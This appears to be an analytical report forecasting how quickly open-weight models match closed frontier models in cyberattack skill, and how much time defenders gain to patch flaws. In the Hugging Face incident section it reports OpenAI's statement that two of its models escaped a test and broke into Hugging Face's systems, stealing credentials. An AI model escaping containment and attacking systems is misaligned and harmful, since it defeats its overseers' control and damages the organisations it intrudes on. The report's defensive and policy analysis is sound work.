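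Anthropic argues that distilling models at scale also requires advanced chips, so export controls limit both distillation and ordinary training. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, which fall under those controls (The Decoder). If he is right, Moonshot's progress is weak evidence of what a developer can do without such chips.

Z.ai is a better test of export controls because it is on the US trade blacklist. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 topped the open-weight rankings using only Huawei chips. That suggests the controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from competing, though they may have slowed them.

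Chips probably matter more for building a new base model than for updating an existing one. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker could do extensive further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without a new base model. Further training on an old base eventually brings little improvement, and a developer short of chips will then fall behind for longer.

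Published methods help every developer. Z.ai released a technical report on GLM-5 along with the weights, so rivals can study the report and train the model further. OpenAI's 264 training tasks came from public competitions and are available to anyone. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a study that found capabilities spreading from a few Chinese developers to others through published techniques and open-weight releases. Once one developer has caught up, others can distil its model instead of a closed one.

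### What limits on copying would change

The table gives a rough value for each driver. The figures are judgements, and they overlap, so nobody should add them together.

| Driver | What would happen to the lag without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to two months longer for discovery and short tasks, less for exploits | One extra training cycle to replace the copied material, at Z.ai's pace |
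| Training on hacking tasks | Up to two months longer for exploits | GLM-5.3 compared with Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Chips, if supply halved | Up to two months longer, and more when a new base is due | Z.ai's two-month cycle at half speed |
| Published methods | Longer by an unknown amount | Nobody can withdraw what is already public |

The estimate for distillation is the least certain, and someone who fully believes the American accusations would raise it. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record on distillation "does not yet show how central it is" to any one developer's work.

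Closed developers can themselves limit copying. Anthropic has tightened checks on the kinds of account that distillers abused most and has built software to detect coordinated requests. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. Blocking 90% of the alleged 16 million exchanges would still leave 1.6 million, about ten times the number DeepSeek allegedly used.

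Withholding a model slows copying more than it slows practice, because nobody can collect the outputs of a model they can't reach. A developer that relied entirely on copying would need perhaps two months after a closed model went on sale to collect replies, train and release. If the closed developer first limited the model to selected defenders for three months, that lag would grow to five months. The restriction wouldn't delay a developer that relied on practice. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's exploit skill even though Mythos Preview stayed restricted throughout, so defenders shouldn't count on a five-month lag.

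Governments can make such campaigns harder or riskier to run. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April, would require officials to name the companies behind them within 180 days and allow the president to freeze those companies' assets. In its memo, the White House promised to share information about the campaigns with American developers. Just Security reports that developers share little with each other, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. It also warns that sanctions would create hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models.

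Even if all of this worked, it would do little about models already public. It could slow whichever developer leads the open-weight field and so determines the lag, but the developers behind it could still learn from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The assessment may be the most useful part of the bill for forecasters, because Just Security expects it to include findings on how much each company's training depends on distillation. Outsiders can already make a rougher assessment by checking whether models fail the same tasks. Suppose a closed model fails 30 of 100 private tasks and an open-weight model fails 40. If the failures were unrelated, the two would share about 12. An overlap of 25 could come from copying or from some tasks being hard for every model, so the tester should also run a closed model that nobody suspects the developer of copying. If that model also fails 30 tasks and shares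 24 of them with the open-weight model, the overlap of 25 is not evidence of copying, but if it shares only 14, the suspicion of copying becomes much stronger.

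## Working out the time defenders can use

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days (4.7 months) before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A company that repairs its own online service could use more than half of that time, but someone who has to wait for an open-source project to write a patch and then for their IT department to install it could use almost none.

### Is the lag an upper limit?

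AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models, so it is tempting to treat it as the longest head start anyone can get. That is correct if three things are true:

- Defenders get the closed model on the day its developer announces it, and no sooner.
- Attackers start using the open-weight model on the day its weights come out.
- The lag runs from the closed model that defenders have to the first open-weight model that matches it, unlike AISI's backward-looking four to seven months.

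A head start ends at the earliest event that gives attackers the capability, so under these assumptions it can be shorter than the lag but not longer. It lasted 16 days against an expert who could misuse GPT-5.5, and 70 days against an attacker who needed less skill than Mythos Preview has and could use GLM-5.2. In these cases the lag is a poor estimate of the head start.

Early access lets defenders exceed the limit. Anthropic began scanning open-source software with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in February, according to a May version of its disclosure dashboard. Its researchers therefore had 181 to 208 days, depending on the start date.

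The limit also fails if attackers are slow to take up a new open-weight model, but there is little evidence on how quickly they do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports Garrity's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same rate as for all flaws. But that count covers flaws that defenders found, and it ends two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. However, the PaperCut operator was using a cheap open-weight model, which nobody has identified, three days after that release. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI argues that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew does, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An optimistic planner could add a week for slow adoption,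 but adding nothing is safer.

The same model therefore gave different defenders very different head starts:

| Defender | Access from | Head start ends | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own researchers | February 2026 | 28 August, GLM-5.3 weights | 181 to 208 |
| Glasswing launch partners, counted from the announcement | 7 April | 28 August | 143 |
| The 150 or so organisations added later | 2 June | 28 August | 87 |
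| Launch partners facing an expert who could misuse GPT-5.5 | 7 April | 23 April | 16 |
| Organisations outside the programme | None | None | 0 |

### The procedure

1. Write down the day on which the organisation first had access to the closed model.
2. Find the earliest event that gives the attacker it fears the same capability.
3. Count the days between the two.
4. Subtract the time needed for onboarding, searching for flaws, triage, writing the fix and installing it.

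As a formula:

usable days = (end − start) − (onboarding + search + triage + fix + installation)

A negative answer means attackers will have the capability before the fix is in place. Counting back from the end of the head start also gives the last day on which defenders can find a flaw and still patch it in time. If triage, fixing and installation take 60 days, a flaw found 50 days before the end will still be open when the head start runs out.

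### How long maintainers take

In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which leaves out those that are slow to patch.

Anthropic's later figures suggest a much longer wait. On 22 May its dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to a copy on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Garrity found that the number of patches had reached 421 by 8 September. Even if all 421 belonged to the May batch, maintainers had fixed only 26% of it after at least 109 days. Excluding reports that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates raises the share to at most 31%. Most flaws in the batch therefore went unpatched for more than three and a half months, longer than the 90 days that researchers normally allow.

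Garrity's count dates from 11 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it is also the nearest record of how many flaws were still unfixed when the head start ended. Anthropic's ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed, or about 1,900 using the dashboard's higher patch count. More than 23,000 other candidates had not been added to the ledger, and an unknown share of those were false or duplicates.

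These figures cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic says this count comes from a survey of only some partners, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The totals don't show how many of these flaws the partners had fixed by 28 August.

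The partners probably fixed a larger share than the open-source maintainers. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a commercially available model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

The dates for one critical open-source flaw are public. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline of Wiz, the security company that found the PHP flaws behind October's PHP2Shell attacks with the help of AI models:

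| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz finds the first flaw, confirms that it is exploitable and reports the flaws | 19 to 24 August | 5 |
| PHP's security team acknowledges the report | 21 September | 28 |
| The team releases patched versions | 21 October | 30 |

Finding and confirming the flaws took five of the 63 days, and the first attacks came before the patched versions did.

### How long organisations take to install patches

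Five measurements from 2025 and 2026 give very different answers:

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit | 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier |
| Moody's, using Bitsight data to February 2026 | Median time to patch | 87 days for known exploited flaws, 107 for others |
| Synack, among its customers | Mean time to fix a flaw | 38 days in 2025, down from 63 in 2024 |
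| Cloud Security Alliance, in a survey of 900 organisations | Time to fix serious flaws, as the organisations reported it | 9% within a day, 74% within one to seven days |
| Detectify, among 1,293 customers | Share of serious flaws fixed within 90 days | 8.3% for public bodies, 46.2% for consumer brands |

Part of the gap between Verizon's and Moody's figures may come from when they start counting. Moody's counts from public disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports Verizon's finding that even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40% of known exploited flaws in the first week after detection.

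Synack's result, covered in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), is the main evidence that organisations are installing patches faster. But Synack sells continuous security testing, and its customers probably patch faster than most organisations.

The survey answers are the least reliable. A company that sells protection for running software sponsored the survey, according to SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*, and organisations may describe their policy rather than what they do. Verizon's median of 43 days also makes it unlikely that most of them fix serious flaws within a week.

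Verizon's and Moody's medians are the most useful for planning, although they describe the period before Mythos Preview. Moody's acknowledges that patching times may have changed since. Companies may be patching faster, but software makers are also publishing more fixes for them to install, so it isn't clear whether patching times have risen or fallen. Microsoft, for example, broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases.

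### The 143 days of Mythos Preview

Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* had the files available for download by 28 August, which confirms the count of 143 days from 7 April. Counting instead to the launch of Z.ai's own service two weeks earlier gives 129 days.

The table applies the procedure to two defenders. One is a launch partner that finds and fixes a flaw in its own online service. The other is an ordinary company that uses an open-source program. A partner finds a flaw in that program, and its maintainers respond as quickly as PHP's team did.

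| Step | Partner's own online service | User of an open-source program |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding and first search | 30 | 30 |
| Triage and reporting | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting for the maintainers' reply | 0 | 28 |
| Writing the fix | 14 | 30 |
| Installing it | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 56 | 136 |
| Left out of 143 days | 87 | 7 |

The 30 days for onboarding and search are based on Anthropic's observation that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws after one month. Some defenders took longer than that to gain access, as Figueiredo reported on 4 June, 58 days after the announcement, that more financial firms were still being given it. The seven days for installation are based on the assumption that the partner installs fixes as quickly as most organisations in the survey claim to.

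The second column is optimistic because its 43 days apply to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and organisations patch those first. Hardly anybody was exploiting the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so Moody's 107 days fits better, and the fix would then arrive 57 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. For a typical open-source flaw from Anthropic's scans, the maintainers would not even have finished the patch.

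With the table's figures, the partner could make use of finding any flaw up to 2 August. For the open-source program, the last useful day was 14 May, 37 days after the announcement. The organisations that joined on 2 June had already missed that date. Their whole head start of 87 days was shorter than the median time organisations take to install a patch for a flaw not known to be exploited.

Users who were slow to install a patch in June, during the head start, ran a smaller risk than users who were equally slow in September. Attackers can use a strong model to turn a published fix into an exploit, as the tests on Firefox and Windows showed, but until 28 August they had no open-weight model as good at this as Mythos Preview.

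### Which step is the bottleneck

Anthropic's dashboards show how fast flaws in open-source software move through each step. The last column is the average over the 164 days between the two dates.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Candidate flaws arrived more than four times as fast as Anthropic and its reviewers reported them, and reports arrived more than six times as fast as maintainers fixed the flaws. Anthropic changed some of its counting rules between the two dates, but the changes were too small to explain these gaps. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws waiting. One more month of head start at that pace would have produced about 100 more patches.

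Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step, and by October outside firms and its own staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It responded on 8 October with a scanner that open-source maintainers can request. This speeds up reporting but leaves the sorting to the maintainers, who already have the longest queue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were undecided.

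VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the slow pace of fixes a staggering failure. Garrity, who wrote it, counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably more accurate, since Garrity himself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. He also found that the ledger's duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in the same two months, so maintainers had probably already learned of some flaws from other sources while Anthropic's reports waited.

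The slowest step depends on who owns the code. Companies that fix their own software are limited mostly by how soon they get access and how fast they can search, so a better model or an earlier start helps them a lot. Open-source projects are limited by their maintainers' time, so funding maintainers would add more protection than another month of restricted access. For everyone who only uses the software, the slowest step is installing the patch, which takes 43 to 107 days and can't start until the patch exists.

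### Software that nobody can patch

A hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business will never get a fix, so its installation time in the formula is infinite and no head start is long enough. Finding another flaw in the scanner changes little, though it may help the owner decide which machine to disconnect first.

Many other systems can be patched but rarely are. In Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), Detectify's chief executive, Rickard Carlsson, says public bodies fix so little because they have a lot of old infrastructure, too few specialists, slow procurement, and systems they can't easily take offline. The affected system may also belong to another department or depend on an old vendor.

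A longer head start helps organisations that fix flaws slowly the least. Public bodies fixed 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days. At that rate, they would fix about 13% in 143 days and about 15% with an extra month. Consumer brands fixed 46.2% in 90 days, and the same calculation gives 63% in 143 days and 70% with the extra month. These estimates overstate the public bodies' progress, because the flaws that remain open are usually the hardest to fix.

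Defences that don't depend on a patch help more. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, says that telling people to patch faster "is not an argument anymore" and recommends dividing networks into segments, so that an attacker who breaks into one machine can't easily reach the rest. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, extra login checks and thorough logs for the same reason. None of this requires access to a frontier model, so an organisation outside Glasswing could have started on 7 April and used all 143 days.

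### Defending with open-weight models

The release of a strong open-weight model ends the head start of selected defenders, but it also gives everyone else the capability. Hugging Face showed in July 2026 how useful that can be.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that ran many thousands of automated actions over a weekend, stole credentials and moved between internal systems. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened. Commercial models blocked the requests, so staff ran GLM-5.2, whose weights were a month old, on Hugging Face's own machines.

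The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The log and the credentials in it also never left Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later announced that the attack came from two of its own models, which had escaped from a test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The open-weight model was probably less capable than these closed models, but it could still help defenders investigate the attack because reading a log is easier than breaking in.

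Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test a model before an incident happens, and to make sure it can run on their own infrastructure. That is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a hospital, which would have to buy or rent powerful hardware and find someone to run it.

Since October, Anthropic has offered a partial alternative, a Defense Access tier that gives vetted security teams models with fewer filters for work that includes incident response. In Anthropic's test on 50 simulated attacks, Opus 5.5 blocked 46 in this tier, all 50 for ordinary customers and none in the tier for authorised attack testing. The model is told to attack in these tasks, so the Defense tier should block most of them. A better test for defenders would be to give each tier the log of a real break-in and see whether the model will read it. Teams also have to pass the vetting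 before they need access, and investigators still have to send the log to another company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks developers shouldn't publish the weights of dangerous models. The figures for fixing flaws and installing patches support Papadatos's view where software needs a patch, because an open-weight model finds flaws for attackers and defenders on the same day and attackers then have fewer steps to complete. Investigating a break-in needs no patch or reply from a maintainer, so those figures don't apply, and a defender who has a model ready can use it within hours.

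## Forecasting the lag

The quickest way to forecast when an open-weight model will match a new closed one is to add the most recently measured lag to the closed model's release date. AISI's latest range is four to seven months, so a closed model released on 1 March should have an open-weight equal between 1 July and 1 October.

### Trying the rule on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so the rule predicts an open-weight match between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out around 28 August, built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. On simulated networks, the predicted window started slightly too late. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and Moonshot had promised its weights by 27 July, 11 days before the window opened.

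This success flatters the rule, because nobody could have made the forecast in April. AISI derived its four to seven months from V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.2 until June. In April AISI's own latest figure was the 6 to 10 months it had measured for the open-weight models of 2025, which it hadn't yet published. That figure would have given these forecasts:

| Closed model | Forecast with 6 to 10 months | First open-weight match | Error |
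|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May to September 2026 | V4-Pro, April 2026, on short tasks | About a month early |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | August to December 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on short tasks | About two months early |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 | GLM-5.3, about 28 August 2026, on exploits | Almost six weeks early |

All three matches came before the forecast window opened. The older figure was more accurate for long attacks, since GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber ranges in June, within the window.

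The newer range has passed one fair test, since AISI published it in July and a reader could have used it to forecast GLM-5.3's arrival a few weeks ahead. But the forecast window was three months long, and developers were releasing a new leading open-weight model every one to two months, so at least one was almost certain to arrive in that time. The forecast only had to be right that the model would be good enough.

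### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Under the rule's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between 3 January and 3 April 2027. If the lag went back to ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, that would move to 3 July 2027.

The lag differs between the stages of an attack, so a forecaster who knows which stage matters can use a more specific range. These dates use the estimates for each stage from earlier, and add GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November:

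| Stage | Lag in months | Match for GPT-6 Astra | Match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | 2.5 to 5 | 18 November 2026 to 3 February 2027 | 1 February to 17 April 2027 |
| Exploit development | 4 to 6 | 3 January to 3 March 2027 | 17 March to 17 May 2027 |
| Intrusion | 5 to 8 | 3 February to 3 May 2027 | 17 April to 17 July 2027 |

AISI measured its lags between release dates, so a forecaster should add them to a release date. The count could arguably start instead in August, before GPT-6 Astra's release, when OpenAI wrote that its preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. That would make every date for Astra up to a month earlier.

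Another estimate uses the progress of open-weight models instead of the lag. Between GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 74.7, or about 11 points a month. At that pace it would reach Astra's 100 in mid-January 2027. The pace will probably slow, because the last few flaws in a test tend to be the hardest. The scores also come from two developers who each tested their own models. And since Astra already has the maximum score, an open-weight model that scored 100 could still be behind it.

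### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the security design. Nobody planted an attack route in the range, so a model had to find its own, if one existed.

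The company has three separately managed networks, for office work, administration and research. Its defenses include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login. AISI told each model to take over the main administrator account of the research network and gave it no other guidance.

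| Model | Released in 2026 | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Late June | None | | |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model's 12 successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, but they don't prove that it always succeeds. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

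AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said. In *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports AISI's view that progress in 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts. When closed models arrive sooner than expected, the whole forecast window moves earlier, but open-weight models also have a higher level to reach.

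The most important of AISI's many caveats is that a misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems they were supposed to reach only after breaking into the company's outer machines. AISI, quoted by Mathur, describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models can do once they are inside a network, but provides little evidence of whether they can get in.

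No security staff watched the network or responded to the attack. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given them time to notice something. One Windows protection was off because it conflicted with the simulation software, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Old equipment would probably have made the attack easier, but the effect of cloud login services is harder to guess.

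AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter protections against dangerous requests. This matters for judging the risk of criminals using Astra today, but much less for forecasting open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

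A lack of internet access and human help also held the models back, and AISI thinks better tools or a bigger budget could improve the results.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly below Sol on ExploitBench, so it would probably fail Zero Energy too. Once an open-weight model succeeds, cost will not be an obstacle to attackers. Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $34 at the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

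In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between networks and to start models from both outside and inside the network. These changes will improve the test but make new scores hard to compare with those in the table. AISI could solve this by rerunning the Astra models on the new version or by keeping the old version for open-weight models.

### The NCSC's expectation for 2027

On the same day, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security quotes his forecast that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027". He based it on a lag of four to six months, which he attributed to AISI. The upper end of AISI's published range is seven months, and Haigh doesn't explain the difference in the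 quoted passages.

Four to six months after GPT-6 Astra's release is 3 January to 3 March 2027, but Haigh forecasts only "during 2027", which would be right for any lag between about 4 and 16 months. His forecast will therefore probably come true, but it is too broad to help a hospital decide whether to finish a project by February or by November.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and don't show a model evading a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, while Verizon reports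 a median of 43 days for flaws that attackers already exploit.

In an earlier assessment covering the years to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give more state and non-state attackers the ability to break into networks. The PaperCut campaign fits that judgement. But the NCSC didn't specify a test or level of skill for the forecast, so nobody can judge its accuracy.

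### Will the lag shrink, hold or grow?

AISI's comparison of 2025 with 2026 and the three matches that came early give some reason to expect a shorter lag. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months once it trained on hacking tasks, and other developers can do the same. If the trend continued, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra before 3 January 2027, less than four months after Astra's release. No open-weight model had matched it on ExploitBench by the end of November.

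More measurements support a stable lag. CAISI put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's average lag for general skill rose from three months in 2025 to four in 2026, so it has not steadily narrowed. If Barry's estimate of six to seven months for hacking is right, an open-weight model would match Astra between 3 March and 3 April.

A steady lag is also plausible if hacking skill comes largely from general gains in coding and reasoning, as AISI thinks. Open-weight developers would then make the same gains some months later, and a sudden jump at the frontier would not necessarily stop them.

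The case for a growing lag starts with AISI's warning that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since repeated the jump in exploit development. There is much less evidence that open-weight models can repeat it in long attacks, because Kimi K3 finished only one run in ten.

Astra has since made another jump, with almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success on Irregular's network scenarios about ten weeks later. It also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once. In July, before that jump, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

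The date when an open-weight model matches Astra depends on how much longer Astra's time horizon is than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If open-weight time horizons double every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated for frontier models in February, an open-weight model would close a twofold gap in late March 2027 and a fourfold gap in mid-August. AISI's short tasks can't show which gap is closer to the real one, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nearly saturated them by May.

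The lag looks most likely to stay stable for exploit development, since both institutes and Anthropic's researchers have measured it at about four to five months. A longer lag is more plausible for intrusion, where open-weight models were already further behind and Astra's jump was large.

### What could break the pattern

The rule assumes that whoever trains a matching model also publishes its weights. By late November that assumption looked weaker than it had in the summer, because Z.ai had not set a date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights and Alibaba had kept Qwen4-Max closed.

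The summer's releases show how much one developer's decision can matter. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to reach its ExploitBench score would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, about ten weeks later. Mythos Preview's lead on exploits would then have lasted 6.9 months instead of 4.7, which is just inside AISI's range. Applied to GPT-6 Astra, the same reasoning gives these dates:

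| What open-weight developers do | Expected match for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Publish weights as quickly as in early 2026 | 3 January to 3 April 2027 |
| The leader holds its weights back for a month | 3 February to 3 May 2027 |
| The leader never publishes, and the runner-up does so ten weeks later | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
| Every leading developer stops publishing | No date |

Open-weight models could still improve in the scenario in the last row. People who already have Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep training it, and Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without building a new base model. Progress would be slower, though, because few outsiders have Z.ai's chips, data and staff. A single theft of weights would also undo the restriction.

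DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are all Chinese, so one rule from Beijing could stop all three from publishing model weights. American rules would have much less effect on the date. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but apparently doesn't cover open-weight ones so far.

Reviewing only closed models before release could shorten the lag. If a review delays a closed model's release by a month while open-weight developers keep working, the measured lag falls by a month, even though the review changes neither side's capabilities. Defenders would also have a month less to use the closed model before open-weight models catch up, unless they could use it during the review.

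Testing open-weight models needn't take long. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before its weights were due. A government could run a similar quick check between a model's launch and the release of its weights, provided the developer gave it enough access. A fuller test would take longer, and the government would still have to decide what to do with a bad result.

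New licences are unlikely to affect the forecast, because they don't change when a criminal can download the model weights. A developer could check each downloader's identity, but one dishonest customer could share the weights with everyone else.

A shortage of chips would matter more. If halving the supply of chips adds as much as two months, as estimated earlier, the end of the window for Astra moves from 3 April to 3 June 2027. The delay would be longer for a developer that needed a new base model to match Astra.

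The following probabilities are a judgement that allows for all of this. They refer to an open-weight model that solves the original version of Zero Energy in most runs, dated by the release of its weights:

- before 3 February 2027: 10%
- from 3 February to 3 May: 40%
- from 3 May to 3 July: 20%
- later or never: 30%

The last figure is large mainly because developers might withhold the weights. Every date should be one to two months earlier for a match on ExploitBench alone.

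### Dates to watch

| By | What to look for | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | An open-weight model scores close to 100 on ExploitBench | The lag for exploits has fallen below four months |
| 31 January 2027 | An institute finds an open-weight model level with Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the closed models of June | If none is, the lag has probably grown beyond seven months |
| 28 February 2027 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.4's weights | If it hasn't, give more weight to the scenarios in which developers withhold weights |
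| 3 April 2027 | An open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench | A match between 3 January and this date means the lag is stable |
| 3 May 2027 | An open-weight model solves the original Zero Energy in most runs | The lag for long attacks is no longer than it was in 2026 |
| 3 July 2027 | Still no open-weight match for Astra on either test | The lag is longer than any AISI measured in 2025 |

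The January check may find that an open-weight model has matched June's closed models even without a new release, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's published ExploitBench score is already within four points of theirs. If an institute finds the three models level, the lag for June's models was about five months.

A missed forecast date could mean that open-weight developers have fallen behind or that they have stopped releasing weights. To tell which, an evaluator can test models that Chinese developers sell without releasing the weights, such as Qwen4-Max. If one of these models solved Zero Energy by May and no open-weight model could, the developers would have kept pace with the frontier, and the delay would come from their decision to withhold the weights.
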